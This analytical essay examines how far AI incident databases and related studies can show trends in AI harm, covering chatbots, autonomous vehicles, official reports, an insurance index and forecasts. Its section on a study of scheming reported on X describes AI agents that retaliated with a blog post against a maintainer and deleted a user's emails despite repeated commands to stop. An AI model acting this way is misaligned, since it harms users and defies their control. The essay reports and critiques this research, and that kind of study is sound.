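The question also covers every conversational AI system, including Google's Gemini and companion apps such as Character.AI and Replika. An update to ChatGPT does not help users of these other systems. The next table shows how the verdict would change under two simple alternatives, using the same method, the same exposure and uncertainty factors of 2 and 1.5.

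| Assumption about 2025 | Harmful responses per conversation | Mitigating | Unclassifiable | Escalating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published estimate | 33% | 59% | 31% | 10% |
| 30% of conversations were with other chatbots, which stayed at 60% | 41% | 36% | 52% | 12% |
| The rate stayed at 60% until 3 October, then fell by 65% | 50% | 15% | 76% | 9% |

Both alternatives are crude. The second, for example, assumes that people used chatbots equally often throughout the year, and heavier use in the final months would lower the average. But either would make "unclassifiable" the most likely category. There is fairly good evidence that ChatGPT improved in October 2025, though it comes from OpenAI, and much weaker evidence that chatbots as a group responded better over the whole of 2025.

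Other companies could settle much of this by publishing the same two figures as OpenAI, for the same periods and with the same definitions. An outside auditor would also need to read a random sample of ordinary conversations, because results on hard test cases don't show how often responses are harmful in normal use.

### Checking the matching program against people

Mengesha and colleagues tested their matching program on the chatbot question and on another about injuries or damage involving autonomous vehicles. Four people rated a sample of incidents for the chatbot question and three people did so for the vehicle question, all without seeing the program's answers. The table gives the average kappa between pairs of people, and between the program and each person.

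| What the rater decides | Chatbots: people with each other | Chatbots: program with people | Vehicles: people with each other | Vehicles: program with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the subject match? | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Does the risk event match? | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Is the incident a full match? | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.69 |

This comparison is fairer than the MIT pilot's, which used a consensus. The program fully matched people's codes slightly more often than people fully matched each other's. It did noticeably worse at coding whether a vehicle incident involved injury or damage.

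The researchers describe the test as a sanity check with negligible statistical power. They used one model, ran it once, and had at most six pairs of people to compare. One rater agreed perfectly with the program on full matches for chatbots, and the researchers suspect this rater may have seen the program's labels. Without that pair, the program's average agreement with people drops from 0.81 to about 0.75, still above the 0.68 between people.

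The sample also included similar numbers of full matches, partial matches and non-matches where enough were available. Full matches are very rare in the database, so kappa would probably be lower on a random sample. A balanced sample also gives little idea of how many relevant incidents the program misses among more than a thousand apparent non-matches.

The raters also estimated the number of harmful events in each incident, but Mengesha and colleagues report no agreement figure for those estimates. The omission matters because 12 records account for at least 10,014 events in this field. A program can identify the right records and still get the number of harmful events badly wrong.

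### Vehicles, where official data exist

The method works better for autonomous vehicles because companies must report crashes. Mengesha and colleagues found 537 relevant reports to NHTSA in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Using industry figures and milestones announced by Waymo, they estimated that mileage rose from about 57 million to about 187 million miles. Reported crashes per million miles fell from 9.4 to about 5.5, and the method gives "mitigating" a probability of 91%.

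Even this result needs some caution, because NHTSA's June 2025 rule changes would lower that year's count without making any vehicle safer. The 2025 mileage also depends on Waymo's share of all autonomous driving, for which the researchers averaged two quite different estimates, 49% and 68%.

Vehicles also offer a rare chance to check whether news-based records alone could have shown a trend. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) used 75 autonomous vehicle incidents from the AIID, spread over 128 months. They sorted the months into phases such as "rare occurrence" and "rapid expansion", and did the same with the collision reports that companies must file in California. Agreement between the two was close to chance (kappa 0.062). This may partly be because the databases cover different events, since the AIID is not limited to California.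 But more than half of the months had no AIID incident, and the average delay before a report was 170 days, so the database could hardly have tracked changes from month to month.

### Why deliberate attacks defeat the method

Mengesha and colleagues found three of the other questions they examined unclassifiable: wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors, AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms, and investment scams that use deepfakes.

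For the arrests, the obstacle is missing records. Nobody systematically counts how often state and local police in the US use facial recognition, and the known wrongful arrests are mostly those that reached a court or a newspaper. A law requiring police to disclose their searches would supply much of the missing information.

Trends in cyberattacks and scams are harder to measure because the people who know most about them have good reasons for secrecy. OpenAI can search its own logs for conversations about suicide, including those in which the chatbot responded well. The equivalent for cyberattacks would be a record of every attempt, including those that failed or that nobody noticed. Firms that stop an attack often deal with it internally, so the available data consist largely of successful breaches and can't show what share of attempts succeed.

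The available breach figures show no consistent trend. In data from the telecommunications company Verizon, confirmed breaches at large financial organisations fell from 117 to 50 between the two periods, while breaches across the financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The organisation's size is unknown for most of the sector's breaches, so the fall among large organisations may be noise.

Victims usually can't tell whether an attacker used AI, either. Mengesha and colleagues get around this by assuming that AI plays some part in nearly all sophisticated attacks on the sector. The assumption may be realistic, but it turns a question about AI into one about cybercrime in general.

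Investment scams raise the same problems and also show how much a trend's classification depends on the definition of exposure. Complaints of investment fraud to the FBI rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025. About 4,400 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI, but there is no comparable earlier figure because that year's FBI report was the first with a section on AI. In their detailed analysis, Mengesha and colleagues define exposure as the number of attempted scams. They suspect that attempts rose faster than losses, which would make the classification "mitigating", but they don't assign one because they can't measure attempts.

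The paper's discussion still describes the same scams as escalating. It treats exposure as nearly flat, which fits a count of US adults whom scammers could reach online or by phone. Both definitions of exposure are defensible. Losses per adult show how much danger the public faces, while losses per attempt show how often a scam works. If scammers sent ten times as many deepfakes and fooled twice as many people, losses per adult would double and losses per attempt would fall by 80%.

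## Official reports, forecasts and insurance models built on incident counts

Mengesha and colleagues could estimate a trend from incident data only by adding company figures, surveys and mileage. Official reports usually cite the incident count alone. An insurance study, a study of deceptive AI behaviour and at least one published forecast are also based on incident counts, and some of their claims need much better data than others.

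### Annual totals in official reports

The most widely copied totals come from the AI Index, Stanford University's yearly survey. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses the AIID as its main source and gives 362 incidents for 2025, up from 233 in 2024. It also charts data from the OECD's monitor, AIM, where the monthly number of incidents peaked at 435 in January 2026. Stanford HAI concludes that reported incidents have risen sharply. The records support that claim, but not the broader claim that incidents themselves have risen sharply.

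Stanford HAI warns that the AIID's manual review is slow and that its coverage leans towards English-language media and prominent cases. It adds in a footnote that totals for past years keep changing. Yet its figure of 233 for 2024 is the same as in the previous year's edition, although AIID editors have since added older incidents, so Stanford HAI seems to have kept its original number. If so, its comparison of 2024 with 2025 is fairer than it looks, because each year's total had about the same time to build up. In a comparison based on a download of the database today, 2024 would have an extra year of late additions.

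Stanford HAI's report also includes a partial check on the trend, from a survey of businesses it ran with the consultancy McKinsey. The share of organisations reporting AI incidents was 8% in both 2024 and 2025, but among those organisations, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. So incidents may have become more frequent without affecting a larger share of organisations. The survey left out China and can't cover private victims of deepfakes, but it doesn't depend on newspapers or editors.

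Publications that reuse incident totals don't always repeat the caveats. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) republishes the earlier totals with warnings about underreporting and revisions. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), a paper on evaluating advanced AI, presents the totals for 2023 to 2025 (149, 233 and 362) as an "acceleration of documented harm". The total grew by 56% in 2024 and 55% in 2025, so there was no acceleration in percentage terms. The AIID also includes near harm and unproven allegations, so not every incident it counts is documented harm. The paper also treats the rising totals as a sign that deployment is growing faster than the capacity to check AI systems, but incident totals can't show this without separate figures for deployment and checking.

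The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is more careful. Its section on criminal uses of AI-generated content charts AIM events labelled "content generation", which have become much more common since 2021. There, the report claims only that reported incidents are rising, and adds that the lack of systematic data makes it hard to assess how much AI increases risk overall. But the label is broader than the section's subject, since it would presumably also cover a lawyer's filing with invented citations. Nobody has published a test of how accurately AIM's software assigns it.

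The same review uses surveys as evidence of prevalence. In one, 2.2% of more than 16,000 people in ten countries said that someone had generated non-consensual intimate images of them. That is about 350 people, almost as many as the incidents of every kind that the AIID recorded for 2025.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (November 2026) makes a stronger claim, using less reliable counts. It charts AIM's incidents and hazards together up to August 2026, and cites incident statistics among its evidence that real-world pressures from "frontier" AI risks are growing. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models, but AIM also covers facial recognition and driver assistance, and can count a newspaper interview about the future as a hazard. A rise in the combined count could therefore come entirely from non-frontier systems or from more public worry.

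The 2026 World Disasters Report, on harmful information during crises, is one step further from the original records. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, it used output from the MIT tracker, which adds model-written labels to AIID incidents. The Red Cross and Red Crescent federation released the report on 5 March (IFRC, 2026). Almost four months later, the MIT team published its first comparison of the tracker's labels with human ratings, covering ten incidents. Any breakdown by type of risk taken from the tracker before then relied on labels that had only been spot-checked.

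*The Deepfakes We Missed* (2026) uses the AIID more modestly, to verify named cases such as the 2024 deepfake fraud against the engineering firm Arup. For volume, it uses sources such as complaints to the FBI instead, because which incidents the AIID includes depends on curation.

### Fewer incidents per unit of use

Insurers need to know the rate of incidents because a policy covers a certain amount of activity. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a July 2026 report on insuring AI agents, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company tried to calculate AI's equivalent of road deaths per mile. It built indexes of incidents and usage for 2023 to 2025 and divided the first by the second.

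The incident index averages four series:

- AIID incidents that involve generative or frontier AI
- OpenAI's disclosures, which combine notices and moderation actions reported under EU law with reports to a US child-protection centre
- Anthropic's disclosures of banned accounts and reports to the same centre
- lawsuits about generative or frontier AI, of which 173 remained after the company removed duplicates and irrelevant cases.

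The usage index combines the number of Gemini and ChatGPT users, daily ChatGPT messages, the amount of text models process (in tokens) and businesses' spending on access to models, which counts double. The company scales each series to equal 1 in 2023 before averaging, so that series with large numbers don't dominate the average.

By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.8 and the usage index 19.3, so incidents per unit of use had fallen by about 80%. The result varies greatly depending on which two series one compares.

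| Incident measure | Growth | Usage measure | Growth | Incidents per use at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All series, 2023–25 | 3.8 times | All series | 19.3 times | 20% of the starting level |
| AIID incidents, 2023–25 | About 2 times | Business spending on models | 25 times | 9% |
| Lawsuits, 2023–25 | About 3 times | Business spending on models | 25 times | 12% |
| OpenAI's disclosures, 2024–25 | 5.1 times | ChatGPT messages | 5.8 times | 88% |

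Only the last row takes both numbers from the same company, and it shows a fall of just 12% in one year. OpenAI may have found more violations because it looked harder, in which case the true rate fell further. The other rows tend to overstate the fall, because they depend on newsrooms, editors and courts, whose capacity can't grow 19-fold in two years as the use of AI can.

If AI systems had caused as many incidents per use in 2025 as in 2023, and the AIID had captured the same share of them, its annual total would have risen from 149 to almost 2,900, by a rough calculation. To reach that total, editors would have had to process about 55 incidents a week, and newspapers would have had to keep covering a growing number of similar stories. The AIID would probably have recorded far fewer, so incidents per use would have seemed to fall even though the actual rate was unchanged.

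The report acknowledges much of this, including the growing underreporting, which favours its conclusion. Other biases work against that conclusion. The companies' figures include attempts that they blocked, and the spending series understates the growth in use because it ignores the falling price of AI. Token counts favour the conclusion, because newer models use many more tokens for the same task. The report doesn't estimate the size of any of these effects.

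They do test whether the result depends on a particular source, by leaving out one or two series at a time. The ratio falls in 44 of 45 combinations. The exception is the combination without the AIID or the lawsuits, where the incident index rises to 146. They attribute this to missing data and are probably right, since OpenAI's series has only partial figures for 2023 and Anthropic's has no usable ones. But then every combination with a sound 2023 baseline includes the AIID, the lawsuits or both, and leaving out one series can't reveal a bias that the remaining ones share.

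The published index values are also hard to reproduce. If four series average 3.77, their sum is 15.08, so removing one can't raise the average above 5.03. Even with only three series, the limit would be 5.66. Yet the published index without the AIID is 5.94. The treatment of missing years may explain the difference, but the paper describes the index only as a simple average.

Benchmark results cited in the same report suggest that AI systems have improved, and none of this shows that they have become less reliable. To cancel the whole decline, the share of incidents captured would need to have fallen to about a fifth of its 2023 level. Usage data for AI is hard to find. Abraham and colleagues, for example, measured exposure to deepfake tools by how many users had starred eight software projects on GitHub. The insurance report describes its own result as directional, based on three yearly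 points and a "fragile" mix of measures. Read that way, the result supports the claim that public incidents and lawsuits have grown much more slowly than use.

An 80% fall in incident frequency would not on its own justify a lower premium per use. An insurer's expected loss is the number of incidents multiplied by their average cost, so it would stay the same if the average cost rose fivefold. The same report gives reasons to expect higher costs. A widely reported case from 2022 concerned an airline chatbot's invented refund policy, whereas in 2025 a solar company sued Google over AI-written search results that it blamed for losing tens of millions of dollars in contracts. The report proposes that insurers pool their own incident data. Insurers know how many policies they have sold, so the pooled data would include the denominator that public databases lack.

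### Scheming reported on X

Newspapers rarely cover a coding assistant that ignores an instruction, so the AIID has few such cases. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) looked for them on the social network X instead. They define scheming as the covert pursuit of goals that differ from those of the system's developer or user. Their count also includes "scheming-related" behaviour that need not be covert, such as openly disobeying a user.

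They collected posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting scheming or surprise, and had either an image or a link to a chatbot conversation. The posts then went through several steps:

| Step | What remained |
|---|---|
| Keyword search | 3,391,950 posts |
| A cheap language model removes clearly irrelevant posts | 183,420 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 scores the evidence from 0 to 9, and posts with 5 or more stay | 895 |
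| Software and manual checks merge posts about the same event | 698 incidents |

The highest score, 8, went to an agent that had proposed a code change to matplotlib, a software library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. The maintainer wrote his own account, and the agent's owner released the agent's instructions, which had not told it to do this. In another case, an agent deleted or archived hundreds of a user's emails despite repeated commands to stop. These cases are good evidence that this behaviour occurs outside laboratories, even if many of the other posts are exaggerated, but they are weaker evidence of intent. Shaffer Shane and colleagues note that the more severe harms they found, such as deleted databases, could also result from a system misunderstanding its instructions.

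To test the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts. Their weighted kappa was 0.70, and Opus 4.6 reached 0.77 against their consensus. As in the MIT pilot, using a consensus as the standard favours the model. The kappa also measures agreement across the whole scale, while the count depends only on whether a post scores at least 5. Of the 698 incidents, 516 (74%) scored exactly 5, so a score one point lower would have excluded them.

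A test on 52 posts is also unlikely to detect the error that would affect the total most, which is giving irrelevant posts a score of 5 or more. If the model did this to one irrelevant post in 1,000, it would add about 180 false posts to the 895, but the test would have a 95% chance of showing no such error.

The main finding is that the number of incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, an increase by a factor of 4.9. Posts that passed the first screening increased only by a factor of 1.7, and negative posts about AI in general by a factor of 1.3, so a general increase in complaints about AI can't explain most of the rise.

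A constant rate of scoring errors can't explain the growth either. The same model scored every month's posts. If it wrongly counted one post in 1,000 as an incident, errors would account for about 31 of the first month's incidents and 53 of the last month's, ignoring duplicates. The remaining incidents would have grown from 34 to 266, almost eightfold, so the errors would have made the growth look smaller than it was.

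People may also have changed what they post, which is a more serious alternative explanation for the growth. The score depends partly on the quality of the evidence, so a partial screenshot may get a 3 and a clear transcript of the same behaviour a 5. If users learned to post fuller transcripts, more incidents would pass the threshold. Shaffer Shane and colleagues could check this by reporting the growth separately for the 182 incidents that scored 6 or more.

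A real increase in incidents could come from wider use of AI agents rather than a greater inclination to scheme. Several new agents came out during the study, including OpenClaw, an open-source tool that can act on a user's email and files. It can delete emails, which a chatbot without such access can't do. If people used agents five times as much in March as in October, a 4.9-fold rise in incidents would leave the rate per use about the same. Shaffer Shane and colleagues have no usage figures and say that they can't reliably track changes in models' propensity to scheme. The 4.9-fold rise is best read as growth in credible public reports on one platform, which is a good reason for AI companies to check their own logs.

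### Forecasts of incident counts

*Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (2025) contains one of the few published projections of an incident total. It uses AIM data for January 2018 to October 2024, in which the monthly count of incidents and hazards passed 500 in late 2023 and peaked at 844 in early 2024. The projected monthly count exceeds 2,500 by 2030 in the worst case, while strong regulation brings it below its level at the time of the projection in the best case.

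The OECD replaced AIM's software the month after the projection's data ended. The old data peaked at 844 a month, but in Stanford HAI's chart, made from the newer data, no month before January 2026 reaches 435. Stanford HAI counted only incidents, not hazards, which explains some of the difference, and the OECD's relabelling of old records may explain the rest. A monthly total of 2,500 would be about three times the old peak but almost six times the new one. In late 2026 AIM was adding about 900 incidents and hazards a month, close to the old peak, but a different set of models had selected them, so these numbers can't be used to tell whether the projection is on course.

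Nobody seems to have published a forecast of an AI incident total and scored it against the outcome by a rule fixed in advance. A question that could be scored fairly is hard to write. For example, the hypothetical question "Will the AIID record more than 500 incidents for 2026?" could refer to incidents added to the database in 2026 or to incidents that happened that year. The AIID's editors announced 109 new records for February to April and 148 for May to July, a pace of about 514 a year. If a tenth of those concern earlier years, only about 463 are from 2026, and the answer would be yes on the first reading and no on the second.

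| What the question leaves open | Higher total | Lower total |
|---|---|---|
| Which year a record belongs to | The year editors added it | The year of the event |
| When to count | Mid-2027, after late reports arrive | 31 December 2026 |
| What to count | The highest incident number | Records left after merges |
| Repeated failures | A new incident each time | Variants of an earlier incident |
| Rules | The older, looser practice | The October 2026 guide, which classes more cases as "issues" |

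The counting date matters more for some types of incident than for others. For self-driving vehicles, the average delay before a report was 170 days. For deepfakes since 2021, Abraham and colleagues found a median delay of one day, though editors may have used the date of the first article as the incident date in some cases. A count on 31 December would therefore miss many of the autumn's self-driving vehicle crashes but few of its deepfakes.

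The way editors record repeated failures could shift the total even more. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) describes the AIID's concept of a "variant", an event with causes, harms and system features similar to those of an incident already in the database. If editors recorded each new voice-cloning scam as a variant, the scams could continue without raising the total. Sidhu and colleagues list the treatment of recurring failures among the field's unsolved problems. The same paper presents software that suggests which existing incident a new report belongs to. If editors adopted such a tool, they might create fewer duplicates, which would lower next year's total without any change in the number of failures.

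Editors' time also limits the total. One editor's search for scams in Southeastern Europe supplied a noticeable part of a quarter's records, so an editor's illness or a new grant could decide a close forecasting question. Forecasters can influence the outcome too, because anyone may submit a report to the AIID, and Sidhu and colleagues mention a leaderboard that encourages people to submit more. Someone who has bet on "yes" could spend December finding and submitting overlooked incidents.

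It would be better to ask forecasters how many separate incidents with a 2027 event date an archived copy of the AIID from 1 July 2028 will contain. The resolution criteria should exclude issues and variants, count merged records once, and name the version of the editorial guide. If editors change the guide, the question could be voided, or two people could recode a random sample under the old rules. A question about growth should compare copies of the same age, such as the 2027 total on 1 July 2028 with the 2026 total on 1 July 2027.

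These precautions make the question fair, but forecasters are still predicting what the database will contain. A better question for forecasting harm would use a figure that doesn't depend on editors' decisions, such as the share of people in a repeated survey who say that someone made intimate images of them.

### When an undercount is still useful

Incident totals can still show a trend when a database misses many incidents, as long as it captures a constant share of them. The definition of an incident, the delay before counting and the effort put into finding cases must also stay roughly constant. One way to test whether a trend is real is to calculate how much the captured share would have to change to produce that trend on its own.

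For the AI Index, a 55% rise in the captured share in one year would be enough to explain the growth in incidents. More public interest in AI or a more active editor could plausibly account for much of that rise. In the scheming study, the share would have to rise almost fivefold in five months, or almost threefold if the growth in screened posts is a fair measure of attention. That is harder to believe, so the growth in that study is more likely to be partly real. The defence is weakest for the insurance index, because its authors suspect that the captured share has fallen a good deal.

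Another defence is that a minimum count is sometimes enough to act on. This holds if the recorded cases are genuine and the action would be worth taking even if there were no others. A single confirmed deepfake fraud can justify a rule that staff must call back on a known number before a large transfer, because the call takes little time. The email case also justifies making an agent ask before it deletes anything.

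A minimum count is much less useful for choosing between problems. A regulator with money for one investigation can't choose by comparing 200 recorded voice-cloning scams with 20 recorded cases of biased hiring software, because most people who lose their savings to a scam eventually notice, while a rejected applicant may never learn that software ranked them.
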